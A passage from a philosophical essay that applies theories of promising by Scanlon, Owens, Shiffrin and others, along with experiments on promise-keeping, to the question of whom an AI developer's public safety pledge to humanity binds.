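The difference also affects how Liberman's two kinds of uncertainty apply. A founder who wonders whether his successors will honour a pledge faces external uncertainty, because his doubt is about other people. For the company, those successors are part of the promisor, so it cannot excuse itself by pointing to new management or impatient shareholders, just as MacDonald cannot excuse himself by pointing to his own weak will.

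## Scanlon's theory of promises as assurance

A developer's promise may not give the schoolteacher in Nairobi a claim, even if it is definite and the developer is able to keep it. That depends on why promises bind people. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave one of the most influential answers in a 1990 article and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his view, a promise binds because it gives someone assurance. When a woman promises a friend that she will come at ten to help him, it is as if she said, "I will be there. Trust me." She tells him what she intends, makes clear that she wants him to believe her, and lets him know that she thinks it would be wrong to stay away once he does.

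Scanlon states the obligation as Principle F (for fidelity), which van Roojen quotes and defends in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*. The principle has six conditions. In the version below, A gives the assurance, B receives it, and X is what A says she will do.

1. A deliberately leads B to expect that she will do X unless he agrees to her not doing it.
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this.
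3. A is trying to make him sure, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that he does.
6. B knows that A knows and wants this.

If all six hold, A has to do X unless B lets her off or she has some special justification, such as an emergency.

The last three conditions rule out hints and tricks. Suppose a woman leaves her diary open so that her anxious brother will read that she plans to visit him. She has raised his expectations on purpose, but she has not promised him anything, because he doesn't know that she meant him to see the page.

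### Why Scanlon does not start from a social practice

Scanlon defends Principle F with contractualism, his general account of right and wrong. On this account, an act is wrong if it breaks principles for living together that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one compares the objections people would have to it with those they would have to the alternatives.

People often have good reason to want to be sure what someone else will do. A weaker rule might let A change her mind as long as she gave warning or paid for any loss, but then B could not be sure of X. Principle F asks more of A, but she can avoid the burden by not setting out to assure anyone or by saying that she might change her mind. So B would have a strong objection to the weaker rule, and A has only a weak one to Principle F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the comparison as one between reasons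 not to be deceived and reasons to deceive. That description is too narrow, because the principle also binds someone who promised sincerely and later changed her mind.

Van Roojen thinks this reasoning also explains why A owes X to B in particular. If A breaks her word, she presumably does so because it suits her, so she has nothing to complain about. But she has ignored B's interests, since he could have released her if he hadn't minded. B's special complaint is harder to explain with theories that base the obligation on a fair social practice, like Rawls's.

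Scanlon also thinks that people can promise without sharing a practice. Liberman (2020) recounts his case of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. Each has lost a hunting weapon on the other's side, and each promises to return the other's weapon. Scanlon's theory therefore suits a pledge to people in nearly two hundred countries, who need not share any custom with the developer. But the theory still requires each person to have heard of the pledge and to want what it offers.

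### Weaker principles that need no promise

Principle F is the strictest of several principles Scanlon proposes about raising other people's expectations. Three weaker ones can apply without a promise.

- **Manipulation.** Lee (2010), in *Scanlon's Principle M*, gives the exact wording. In short, A may not get B to do something he would not otherwise do by leading him to expect a return that she has no intention of making, if she can foresee that he will lose significantly by it.
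- **Due care.** A must take care not to give people false but reasonable expectations about what she will do, if she has good reason to think that relying on them would cost those people a lot.
- **Loss prevention.** If A has already created such an expectation, on purpose or through carelessness, she must take reasonable steps to keep B from losing by it.

A timely warning often satisfies the duties of due care and loss prevention, and compensation sometimes does, but Principle F requires A to do what she said she would do. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, illustrates this difference with Scanlon's case of the Guilty Secret. A man asks someone to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have behaved the same way without the promise, so he has not relied on it in any practical sense, and a warning that the story was about to come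 out would not help him. He wanted to be sure of the other person's silence, and the other person owes it to him because they promised it.

### Five people and one pledge

Suppose a small nonprofit developer states on its website, "We promise humanity that we will not release a model until outside experts have tested it for dangerous abilities." Three years later it has strong competitors, and it plans to release its next model without the tests. The promise is definite and the developer is able to keep it, so the only open question is who has a claim to the tests.

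An early donor asked the founders over lunch whether they would really wait for the experts. They said yes and pointed to the pledge, and she gave them a million dollars. The founders led her to expect the tests, and her question showed them that she wanted to be sure of them. They answered to reassure her, and her gift gave them good reason to think they had succeeded. Both she and the founders understood all this, so the six conditions hold and the developer owes her the tests. The developer can't discharge this duty by returning her money, but it can ask her to release it from the obligation. If the founders never meant to wait, they also manipulated her at lunch, which would still be wrong even if the tests later went ahead.

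An employee left a better-paid job to join the developer because of the pledge. If he raised the pledge at his interview and the recruiter told him it was firm, he is in the donor's position. If he never mentioned it, the developer doesn't know that he wanted this assurance, so Principle F, read strictly, does not cover him. The principle of loss prevention still applies if the developer has good reason to think that some of its staff came because of the pledge. The developer should then tell him about the change early enough for him to look for other work, and perhaps help with the cost of leaving, but he can't insist on the tests.

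An official had drafted a rule that would have made such tests compulsory. The developer's lobbyist showed her the pledge and assured her that the rule was unnecessary, so she put the draft away. All six conditions hold here too. Since she wanted the assurance for her work, the claim probably belongs to her office and passes to her successor. The weaker principles fit her case less well because they concern losses to the person who formed the expectation. If the developer breaks its word, the people the rule would have protected lose, but she does not. If one treats her agency as the person, and its failure to protect the public as the loss, the developer has to warn the agency in time for it to bring the rule back.

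None of Scanlon's four principles gives a claim to someone who read a newspaper article about the pledge, believed it and gave it no further thought. He expects the tests to happen, but he doesn't want assurance that they will, so the second condition fails. He also hasn't changed his plans, and he loses nothing by having believed the article.

A farmer who has never heard of the developer has no expectation for it to disappoint, so her case does not meet the first condition of Principle F. The weaker principles also depend on expectations, so the pledge gives her no claim under them either. She could reasonably reject a principle that let the developer endanger her carelessly, but she could do so even if the developer had made no pledge.

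| Person | Expects the tests | Wants to be sure, and the developer knows it | Developer means to assure them and has reason to think it has | All this is in the open | What the pledge gives them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A claim to the tests |
| Employee who asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A claim to the tests |
| Employee who did not ask | Yes | Wants to be sure, but the developer does not know | Doubtful | No | Early warning, perhaps help with leaving |
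| Official | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A claim to the tests, probably for her office |
| Newspaper reader | Yes | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Farmer | No | No | No | No | Nothing |

Between the donor and the indifferent reader, there may be millions of people who were worried about AI and felt relieved when they read about the pledge. The developer doesn't know any of them by name. Suppose a ferry company posts a notice on an island promising that its last boat will wait for every day-tripper. A visitor who reads it and stays for dinner seems to have a claim to a place on the boat, even though the company doesn't know she exists. Scanlon words his principle for two individuals, but his reasons support reading it to cover strangers like her, because she needs assurance as much as a friend would and the company knows that some visitors will read the notice and want to count on it. On this reading,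 a pledge to humanity could give claims to a great many strangers.

It would still not reach the farmer, who may be in more danger from an untested model than the donor is. This is the theory's most uncomfortable result. The theory also makes the number of claims depend on publicity. A developer that advertises its pledge widely takes on obligations to more people than one that leaves it on an obscure page. The farmer could gain a claim next year if a neighbour told her about the pledge while the developer still stood by it.

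The farmer benefits indirectly, because tests that protect the donor also protect her. But if the donor, the employee and the official all agreed to let the developer skip the tests, the farmer could not object as a promisee.

### The circularity objection

Principle F applies only if B expects A to do X. With most promises, though, B's main reason to expect this is that A is now obligated to do it. B's trust therefore seems to depend on the obligation it is supposed to create.

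Several philosophers had objected that Scanlon's account is circular before Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace sharpened the objection in 2003. Van Roojen sets out their argument. For B to gain assurance that A will do X by thinking about Principle F, the principle must already bind A. It binds her only if B already expects her to do X, and he expects that only if he already has the assurance. So something other than Principle F must have assured him first.

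Kolodny and Wallace answer with a hybrid theory. People have a general duty to do their part in a fair and useful practice such as promising, so B has a reason to expect A to keep her word. Once he expects it, Principle F also applies, so A owes the performance to B, who has a special complaint if she disappoints his trust. The hybrid theory would not add any promisees to the table, since the farmer has no more of an expectation than before.

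Van Roojen doubts that Scanlon needs this help. He points out that nothing in Principle F has to come first in time, since all its conditions can come true together. He thinks the real worry is about reasons for belief. B's belief that A will act seems well supported only once B holds it, which makes it look like wishful thinking. Van Roojen replies that other respectable reasoning has the same feature.

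Some beliefs do seem to come true because people hold them. If everyone in a town believes that the others will gather in the square at noon, each has a reason to go, and the belief comes true. A shared belief that nobody would come would also come true. Similarly, if B trusts A's promise, she has an obligation and his trust is reasonable, but if he doubts her, she has none and his doubt is reasonable. So trusting a promise need not involve a mistake, but B still needs a reason to trust A rather than doubt her. A's statement of what she intends can provide one if he has some reason to think her honest. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be its record and the sacrifices it has already accepted. When OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, it was a nonprofit with no shareholders expecting a return, which gave readers a reason, apart from the commitments themselves, to expect it to keep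 them.

Van Roojen also turns the charge of circularity against the hybrid theory. If the obligation to keep promises depends on an existing practice, he argues, the people who started the practice had no such obligation and must have kept their promises because they wrongly thought they did. But they need not have made that mistake. David Hume thought that people first kept their word out of self-interest, because they could see that everyone gained by it, and only later came to regard it as a moral matter.

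### The friend whom nobody believes

Scanlon discusses a case that causes more trouble for his theory. The Profligate Pal has broken so many promises that his friends no longer believe him. Suppose he asks one of them for a loan and promises to repay it. She doesn't believe him but gives him the money anyway. Principle F does not apply, because she doesn't expect repayment and he has no good reason to think she does. Yet most people would say that he ought to repay her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of expectation theories must either deny this or find another source for the obligation.

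A loan is an easy case, because borrowing money may be enough to create a duty to return it. Suppose instead that an unreliable man promises to drive a friend to the airport, and she books a taxi as usual. If he forgets, she loses nothing, because she hadn't even hoped he would come. Still, it would be strange for him to defend himself by saying that he is so unreliable that his promises don't count.

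One could loosen the principle so that A has an obligation whenever she offers B an assurance he would be entitled to count on, even if he does not count on it. That gives the right answer about the airport. But B's claim then comes from what A offered him rather than from what he came to expect, which gives up much of Scanlon's explanation. It also brings the theory closer to the view that promising is a power to create obligations directly.

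This case matters for pledges to humanity because many people distrust technology companies. Under the original principle, only people who believe a pledge have a claim. A company that broke its first pledge would therefore owe less under its second, and could eventually escape such obligations by becoming so distrusted that nobody believed its pledges. This result seems perverse enough to count against the theory.

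However, the problem affects only new pledges. A person who in 2023 believed Anthropic's commitment to pause had the relevant expectation. If the other conditions held, losing faith in 2026 does not remove her claim, because Principle F is meant to prevent that disappointment.

### Reliance and trust

Other philosophers agree with Scanlon that promises work through the promisee's state of mind but disagree about which state matters. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks that someone who gives her word invites another person to rely on it. *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation* (Roth 2016) quotes her definition, which also requires the other person to receive and accept the invitation. Thomson calls this "uptake", a word used more narrowly here to mean only grasping that someone is making a promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that breaking a promise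 wrongs the promisee only if he suffers some loss. That fits the donor and the employee, but it makes the Guilty Secret hard to explain unless embarrassment counts as a loss. Daniel Friedrich and Nicholas Southwood think that promising is an invitation to trust, which involves a certain faith in the promisor's character. Their view also fits the donor, who liked the founders and believed in them. It may exclude the official, who could have thought the developer unscrupulous and expected it to keep the pledge only because breaking it would look bad. Neither view implies that the farmer is owed anything.

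### Experiments on why people keep promises

Economists have studied the related question of what moves people to keep their word. People may dislike disappointing someone whose hopes they have raised, or they may care about the promise itself. These motives are hard to separate because a promise normally raises hopes.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) reports a laboratory experiment in Jena, Germany, in which 192 students exchanged messages in pairs, with a new partner in each of eight rounds. A random draw then made one of each pair the decider. The decider could keep 14 euros and leave the partner with nothing, or take 10 euros and give the partner a five-in-six chance of winning 12. Most students had promised beforehand to make the generous choice. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a different partner. These deciders knew about the switch and could read what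 someone else had promised the new partner, but the partner did not know whether a switch had happened. So a new partner who had received a promise had about the same hopes as the old one.

Deciders who had promised to be generous were generous 73% of the time to the person they had promised. With a new partner, they were generous 54% of the time if someone else had made that partner the same promise and 52% of the time if no one had, so other people's promises made almost no difference.

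*Promises, Expectations & Causation* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a version of this experiment run in Rome, also with 192 students. The chance of a switch was either 25% or 75%, and partners who had received a promise expected less when a switch was likely. Deciders knew this, but it did not make them less likely to keep their own promises. They kept 51% when the partner's expectations were high and 58% when they were low, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

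In both experiments the two students could write to each other, and they often exchanged the same promise, which is closer to a bargain than a pledge. *Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) reports an experiment in which only the future decider could send a message. The partner then chose whether to trust the decider or take a small guaranteed payment. Among 226 students in Rome, the result was nearly the opposite of Vanberg's. Deciders kept their own promises 74% of the time and honoured a stranger's promise 70% of the time, compared with 59% when the partner had received no promise.

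| Generous choices by deciders who had promised | To the person they promised | To a new partner with someone else's promise | To a new partner with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg, two-way messages | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, two-way, switch likely | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2018, two-way, switch unlikely | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, 2021, one-way messages | 74% | 70% | 59% |

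Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, also used one-way messages and also found that expectations matter. In their experiment with 280 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, each decider stayed paired with the person who had received the promise. A random device then set the chance that the decider would be able to give anything at either five in six or one in six. The partner knew the odds, and so had higher or lower hopes. Deciders who had promised and were able to give chose amounts worth $7.08 on average when hopes were high and $6.48 when they were low. Among deciders who had not promised, the difference was not statistically significant. People seem to care more about hopes that their own promise supports.

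Pledges to humanity are one-way, so the one-way experiments are the closer comparison, and both favour the explanation based on expectations. But two experiments with students are limited evidence, and the students in Rome and Jena may differ in other ways.

A few experiments come closer to the farmer's case, because some promises never arrived. In *Moral Intuitions of Promise Keeping* (Ederer and Stremitzer, 2018), a computer delivered some promises and not others, and told the sender which. The 74 students who faced an all-or-nothing choice kept 46% of the promises that arrived and 41% of those that did not, which is not a clear difference. Among another 33 who could give part of the money, 73% of those whose promise had arrived gave something, against 53% of the others. *Why do people keep their promises?* (Schwartz, Spires and Young, 2018) found that only delivered promises affected what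 people did. Promises that arrived too late to influence the partner's decision to trust had a smaller effect. So people tend to feel less bound by a promise that nobody has heard.

Developers usually write "we commit" rather than "we promise", but the choice of word may matter little. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students near a cafeteria. In the first, 63% of those who had promised to pay back at least half of four euros did so, compared with 22% of those who simply had the choice. In the second, 54% of those who had promised to post a card did so, compared with 52% when the researchers left out the word "promise".

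### What motives can show about obligations

Principle F is about what people can reasonably demand of each other, so none of these results settles whom, if anyone, a developer owes. A debtor owes the money even if he repays it only out of vanity or never repays it. In the one-way experiment in Rome, 70% of deciders did what a stranger had promised, but hardly anyone would say that the stranger's promise obligated them. The students who kept promises that never reached their recipients may likewise have acted from habit or pride.

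The experiments are more useful for answering the circularity objection. If people tend to keep their word simply because they gave it, as Vanberg's results suggest, then B has a reason to expect X that does not depend on Principle F, which is the independent source of assurance Kolodny and Wallace asked for. They could reply that people keep their word for its own sake only because they grew up with the practice of promising, and the experiments can't rule this out.

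It is also unclear how far the results apply to companies. The students decided alone, for a few euros or dollars, and many still broke their promises. A board that answers to investors may feel less guilt about disappointing strangers than a student feels about disappointing a partner. Someone who reads a developer's pledge therefore has less reason to rely on it than a partner had to rely on a student's promise. If she seriously doubts that the developer will keep the pledge, Principle F gives her no claim.

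## Owens and Shiffrin on promising as a power

Under Scanlon's theory, someone who has never heard of a developer's pledge, or doesn't believe it, has no claim to have it kept. Under a rival family of theories, belief doesn't matter, because a woman who promises a friend a lift creates her obligation by telling him she is taking it on, not by changing what he expects. Philosophers use the term "normative power" for the ability to create or cancel an obligation by communicating the intention to do so.

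Owens and Shiffrin disagree about what the power to promise is for. Owens (2006) argues in *A simple theory of promising* that people want authority over one another's conduct. Shiffrin (2007) argues in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism* that people need promises in order to treat one another as equals. This disagreement affects whether a developer could use the power to give claims to billions of strangers.

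### Raz's test

The idea of a power comes from law. A woman who signs a will changes who will inherit her house. If she moves to another town, she also changes her legal position, since she now owes local taxes to a different authority, but people rarely move for that reason. In *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, Murphy (2025) recounts Joseph Raz's 1972 argument that only the signing exercises a legal power, because people normally sign wills in order to bring about the legal change.

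Raz then extended the idea to morality. Legal powers exist because of rules, which may be foolish. A dean can suspend students for protesting in the library if the university's rules allow it, even if a committee would make better decisions. Raz held that where there are no such rules, people have a moral power if it is valuable for them to have it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that the power to promise "expands people's ability to fashion their lives", because committing themselves to others helps them cooperate and form trusting relationships. He thought this value was enough to show that they have the power.

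Murphy, who thinks promises bind only through a useful social practice, objects to that last step. The fact that it would be good if people had a power does not seem to imply that they have it. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks such reasoning may have a place in ethics, admits that nobody could use it to prove that there is an afterlife. Raz defended this kind of reasoning with the example of charity. If people had a duty to give, they would give, and it is good that they give, so other things being equal they have the duty. Murphy replies that believing in the duty is what would make people give, and they could believe in it even if it did not exist. He thinks Raz reasons like a legislator, who can enforce a rule and so can ask what would happen if everyone followed it.

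This is a strong objection to using Raz's test on its own. Even if the world would be better if developers could bind themselves to everyone, that would not be enough to show that they can. Owens and Shiffrin have stronger arguments because each identifies something more specific that people would lack without promises.

### Why nobody has to expect performance

In Shiffrin's version of Scanlon's Guilty Secret case, Hedda promises Harold to keep his embarrassing story quiet. Harold is so anxious, and so sure that the story is irresistible, that he tells her he expects her to reveal it. Revealing it would only confirm his expectation, but she is still obligated to keep quiet. Scanlon's theory has trouble explaining why. The power view can explain it simply, because Hedda told Harold that she was taking on the obligation, and his pessimism does not cancel it.

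Shiffrin also extends the case of the Profligate Pal, whose friends no longer believe his promises. In her version, the lender tells him that the money is not a gift and that she wants him to shape up and repay it, though she isn't confident he will. Shiffrin thinks he owes her repayment because he promised. She adds that if a bad record could stop his promises from binding, he could never recover from it, because he could no longer make binding promises and show that he had learned to keep them.

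By the same reasoning, public distrust does not weaken Anthropic's newer commitments to delay. But Harold heard Hedda's promise, so his case shows that a promisee need not believe a promise, without showing that he can be unaware of it.

### Owens's authority interest

Suppose Ann promises Ben a lift home. Ben can now decide whether she has to drive him. Owens thinks that people often want this kind of say for its own sake, as well as wanting to know how they will get home. He calls this an authority interest, and contrasts it with the interest in information that Hume, Scanlon and most others think promises serve.

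Owens begins his case against theories based on information with predictions. A woman and a man are invited to the same party, and he will enjoy it only if she stays away. She tells him that, according to her doctor, a vaccine will keep her in bed for two days. Her prediction may be better information than a statement of her intentions, since she could change her mind. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, she can go to the party, though she should perhaps warn him. If she had committed herself to staying away, a warning would not be enough. Altman's forecast that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with others on safety before going further is also a prediction. It should be honest and well founded, but OpenAI has no duty to make it come true.

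People can also give information while refusing to be bound. Someone can say she has decided to join a demonstration and that it makes sense to save her a seat on the coach, but add that she isn't promising. Her listener can rely on her as much as before. Anthropic did much the same when it called the goals in its safety roadmap nonbinding.

Owens's best example is a promise that makes performance less likely. Ann hates being bound. If Ben accepts her statement that she intends to drive him, she will do it cheerfully. If he insists on a promise, she may resent it and back out at the first small obstacle. They both know this, so the promise makes Ben less confident that she will drive him. It still puts Ann under an obligation she did not have before, so the obligation can't come from an increase in his confidence.

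Owens can also use the authority interest to answer a case of Murphy's. On Sunday two farmers, Bert and Kurt, agree that Kurt will help Bert on Monday and Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him on Tuesday, and he calls off the deal. Murphy argues that Bert is no worse off than he was that morning, while Kurt has saved a day's work, so only the wider benefits of a practice of promising could justify holding Kurt to his word. Owens can reply that Bert has lost the right to decide whether Kurt helps him. Murphy could still ask whether that right is worth a day of Kurt's labour.

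### Wronging someone without harming them

Suppose Ben is out of shape and the long walk home would do him good. If he still wants the lift Ann promised him, she may not leave without him for the sake of his health. If she does, she wrongs him even if he gets home fitter and in a good mood. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, holds that breaking a binding promise always wrongs the promisee, who can then choose whether to forgive it. The breach need not damage even his authority interest. Ann ignored Ben's right to decide, but she did not take it away.

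A developer that promised outside tests and skipped them therefore could not defend itself by pointing out that the model turned out to be harmless, because it would still have wronged everyone it owed the tests to.

Owens also describes how a promise should affect the promisor's thinking. A man who has promised to go on holiday with a friend should not seriously weigh a more attractive invitation that arrives later. He may take account of an injury he suffers just before they leave. If the injury alone justifies staying at home, he does not wrong his friend. But if the injury is fairly minor and he stays only because the other invitation tips the balance, Owens thinks he wrongs his friend, even if staying is justified all things considered.

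Anthropic gave both sorts of reason for dropping its commitment to pause. The argument that pausing alone would leave the world less safe is like the injury, and the prospect of falling behind competitors is like the better invitation. If the safety argument was not enough by itself and commercial pressure made the difference, Anthropic wronged whoever held a claim under the old commitment, even if dropping it was the best thing to do.

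### Authority shared with billions

Owens thinks people want a say in someone else's conduct when their own decisions depend on it. For example, it makes no sense for Ben to wait at the office unless Ann is going to drive him. The schoolteacher in Nairobi may be deciding whether to spend her savings on a two-year course that could be worthless if AI soon does most of the work it prepares her for. Her decision depends on what AI developers do, and she has more at stake than Ben. She can want a say in what a developer does even though she could not make it obey her, just as the smoker in Owens's example insists that it is for him to decide whether he smokes, although he knows he can't stop.

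So she does seem to have an interest in authority over developers. That interest explains why a promise would be worth having, but it does not give her any authority, just as Ben's interest in a lift gave him none before Ann promised him one.

Each person also gets less from a promise to billions than Ben gets. Suppose a coach driver promises forty passengers that he will wait until ten. Any passenger can insist that he wait, but no single passenger can free him to leave early, because the other thirty-nine still have their claims. Each passenger therefore has a veto, but not the final say that Owens thinks promisees want. Likewise, when a promise is made to eight billion people, each has only a veto and the standing to complain in their own name and to forgive.

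Giving everyone a veto also has drawbacks. If a developer promised the whole world to hold back a model for six months, and almost everyone came to want it sooner, a single person could still insist on the delay. By Raz's test, this counts against a power to give every human being a separate claim, at least when the pledge has no exceptions. It counts less against that power when the pledge is to take a precaution that hardly anyone would want to waive.

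### Shiffrin on promises between equals

Shiffrin compares promising with consent. Just by communicating her will, a patient can permit a doctor to examine her, which would otherwise be an assault. Without this power, people could hardly touch one another or share a home, so Shiffrin thinks any plausible idea of autonomy includes the power to consent. She argues that it also includes the power to promise.

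Her main example concerns two friends who cannot make promises. One wants to move to another city, but only if her friend comes too. He intends to come, but he has other good options and may change his mind. She is more vulnerable than he is, and everything she can do about it is bad for the friendship. She can protect herself by giving up the plan, or try to influence him by offering favours or making his other options less pleasant. She can also keep arguing, and perhaps humiliate herself by dwelling on how disappointed she would be. If he could promise to come, the conversation could stop there, even if he still wasn't convinced that moving was the better choice.

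Shiffrin argues that people can have decent relationships, that they could not have them without the power to promise, and that they must therefore have that power. This largely avoids Murphy's objection to Raz, because it starts from what people can plainly do rather than from what it would be good for them to be able to do. A defender of the social practice view could answer that people invented promising to make such relationships possible. Shiffrin replies that, if so, they owed it to one another to invent it, and that little disagreement would then remain.

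By promising, the friend gives up his right to decide about the move on its merits. Shiffrin describes this as transferring the right to the other person. On this view, a company that promised to pause cannot drop the pause just because it now thinks pausing is unwise, since it no longer has the sole right to make that judgement.

If a promise literally transferred a right, a pledge to humanity would be hard to explain. The friend has only one right to decide whether he moves, and he could not give the whole of it to two people, let alone eight billion. Yet a man can promise both his parents that he will be home for Christmas. Owens doubts, for different reasons, that anything passes from promisor to promisee. It is simpler to suppose that the son gives up his freedom to stay away and each parent gains a claim, which is enough for Shiffrin's argument.

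### Whether Shiffrin's argument reaches strangers

In some passages, Shiffrin confines the argument to personal relations. Her main claim is about "the ability to engage in special relationships in a morally good way". She calls promises between friends and intimates "central, though not exclusive, cases", and leaves "the role of promising among strangers" to a fuller account. She also cites Raz's remark that "promises between strangers are the exception" and that theories built on them will be distorted. Her example also depends on friendship, and the schoolteacher has no friendship with OpenAI that pleading could spoil.

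Other passages suggest that binding oneself matters most where one party is powerful and the other vulnerable. Promises often ask for trust, Shiffrin writes, "in situations in which there is a local imbalance of power or vulnerability". She thinks this explains why even children with devoted parents insist on promises. Parents decide most of what happens to their children, and when they promise a child something, they "in a limited domain, share power with them". She says many of the same points apply to "less robust interactions between strangers", who use explicit promises more than friends do because they can't rely on knowing each other well. An AI developer has far more power over the schoolteacher than she has over it, and she can't get away from it as she could from a bad friend.

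The broader reading fits Shiffrin's reasons better, but it weakens her argument. Friends have no good substitute for promises, whereas the public can manage a developer's power through means such as laws, inspections and compensation. It is therefore harder to argue that the public and a developer could not have decent relations without a promise. Still, once people have the power to promise, there is no obvious reason why it should work only between friends. A woman who can bind herself to a friend can surely bind herself to a stranger on a train. Shiffrin's argument thus allows for promises to strangers, but it does not show that a company needs to be able to make one to everybody.

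However, Shiffrin discusses an example from the legal scholar Charles Fried in which strangers send a man a note promising to have only two children. She thinks this probably does not bind them, because he has no connection with them or with what they promise. The exposed public does have a connection with what AI developers promise, since it bears the risk.

Shiffrin's second explanation of why promises bind is that it is wrong to invite someone's trust and then act against the invitation, even if she never gave her trust, just as it is wrong to tell a lie that nobody believes. On this account, a company that asked the world to trust it and then acted against that invitation would wrong the people it had asked, whether or not they were its friends.

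### A promise that strengthens an existing reason

Owens thinks people can create an obligation where there was no reason to act. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind defend a more limited power. They think every valid promise has a point, which is a reason to do the promised thing for the promisee's sake. This reason exists before the promise, and the promisor communicates it by promising. Her promise then turns the reason into a duty by giving it more weight and ruling out many opposing considerations.

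This explains why some promises bind more than others. If Ethan promises to look after Felicity's horse while she is away, he has a stronger obligation than if he promises to look after her thyme. The promise in effect multiplies the reason he already has, so it adds more to a strong reason than to a weak one and can't create a reason where there was none.

Suppose a developer pledges to make a medical AI system available to everyone. The developer already had a good reason to help a woman who lives two days from the nearest doctor, and less reason to help a man who lives next to an excellent hospital. If both are promisees, then on Riedener and Schwind's view she has a much stronger claim, although the pledge is worded the same for both. On Owens's theory, the two would have the same authority. Riedener and Schwind also think that a promise to a close friend binds more than the same promise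 to someone met on a train, so a promise to strangers needs a weightier point to bind as strongly.

But need does not make anyone a promisee, just as Greg's need for a couch did not make him one. Riedener and Schwind grant that a promisee must accept the promise in some form. On their account, if people's interest in safe AI already gives developers a duty, a pledge could still add weight to that duty and shield it from competing considerations.

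The point also limits how a promisor can change her promise. Eve promises to wear her red jacket so that Joel can find her in a crowd. She can wear a yellow coat instead if it is just as easy to see and she tells him in time. Alice promises to meet Brandon at a pub because he has had a bad week. She can't send him a box of records instead, because he might reasonably prefer her company. By this standard, Anthropic could have replaced one safeguard with another at least as good, but could not have replaced a pause with public goals if the people at risk could reasonably prefer the pause.

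Anthropic's better defence is that its promise to pause had lost its point, because pausing alone would no longer make anyone safer. Promises can lapse in this way. Leo promised Karen a model ship for her collection, but he need not hand it over once she has sold the collection and wants the ship for firewood. Riedener and Schwind do not, however, let the promisor alone judge whether the point is gone. Rose promised to help with the baptism of Sam's daughter, for the good of the girl's soul, and then lost her faith. She still owes Sam her help if he could reasonably go on believing in baptism after hearing the arguments that changed her mind. Likewise, Anthropic is still bound by its promise if people who know its argument about careless competitors can reasonably think that pausing alone would help.

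Riedener and Schwind use their account against what Owens calls "bare wrongings", in which someone breaks a promise that there was no independent reason to keep. If Yuri promises Zora to count the blades of grass in his garden, and both admit this is useless, Riedener and Schwind think he has not really promised anything. That seems right, but it does not affect most of Owens's view. Riedener and Schwind count a harmless wish as a reason, so if Zora wanted the grass counted, Yuri's promise would have a point. Harold's wish for secrecy likewise gives Hedda's promise a point, even if gossip would do him no harm.

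### Promisees who cannot use their authority

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection to Owens, from the philosopher James Stacey Taylor. Owens explains promises by the authority they give to promisees, but the dead and the absent cannot exercise authority. His theory therefore seems unable to explain how anyone could owe it to them to keep a promise. This would be a serious problem for a pledge to humanity, because the farmer who has never heard of the developer can't demand tests she doesn't know about.

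Owens can answer part of this by repeating that people want to have the right, whether or not they can use it. A man who inherits a house may own it for months before he learns of it, and anyone who burgles it in the meantime wrongs him. But Owens also thinks that a promisee must accept a promise, and the farmer has had no chance to do that.

Albrecht (2018), in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, argues that a promise can bind someone directly to a promisee who cannot acknowledge it. According to the Encyclopedia, a promisor who is already responsible for the promisee can accept the promise on his behalf, as parents do when they promise a small child a good education. A developer has no such responsibility for the farmer, and it can't acquire one by announcing a fiduciary duty to humanity, because that announcement is itself the promise that someone has to accept. If the developer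 could accept the promise on the farmer's behalf, it could also release itself from it.

Hallie Liberto's reply suits the farmer's case better. She argues that uptake, which in this debate means both understanding and accepting a promise, has a "backward reach". An obligation can begin before the promisee takes up the promise, as long as she can do so later. For example, a promise in a letter could bind the sender while the letter is still in the post. This argument does not help the dead, but it can apply to the farmer because she is alive and could still learn of the pledge.

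### What the theories imply for a pledge to humanity

In the earlier example, a small developer promised humanity outside tests. Under Scanlon's theory, the newspaper reader had no claim because he did not want any assurance. Under Owens's theory, he can have one. He knows about the promise, and Owens thinks silence usually counts as acceptance, since a promise is normally a benefit. For Owens, the farmer has a claim only if she can accept later. Shiffrin requires only that the promisee has not rejected the promise, so the farmer can more easily have a claim. If Riedener and Schwind are right and the farmer is a promisee, her claim may be weightier than the donor's, because she may be in more danger.

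All these theories give the developer more control over whether it has promised anything. Owens thinks nobody can promise by accident. He discusses a man who believes he is at a wedding rehearsal, with an old girlfriend standing in for his fiancée, but the ceremony is real. Owens thinks the man has no obligation to the old girlfriend. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed and held that people are bound if others can reasonably take them to be binding themselves.

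This disagreement matters a lot for companies. Suppose the staff who drafted a charter wrote "we commit" for publicity, and nobody at the company meant to take on an obligation. On Owens's theory, the company would have misled people but promised nothing. It would be bound if it had meant to take on the obligation, even if it never meant to honour it. Shiffrin is closer to Atiyah, since she thinks acting in a way that people would reasonably take as a commitment can be enough. Her rule seems better for companies because, unlike the man at the wedding, who made an honest mistake, a company chooses its words carefully and can easily deny afterwards that it meant to bind itself.

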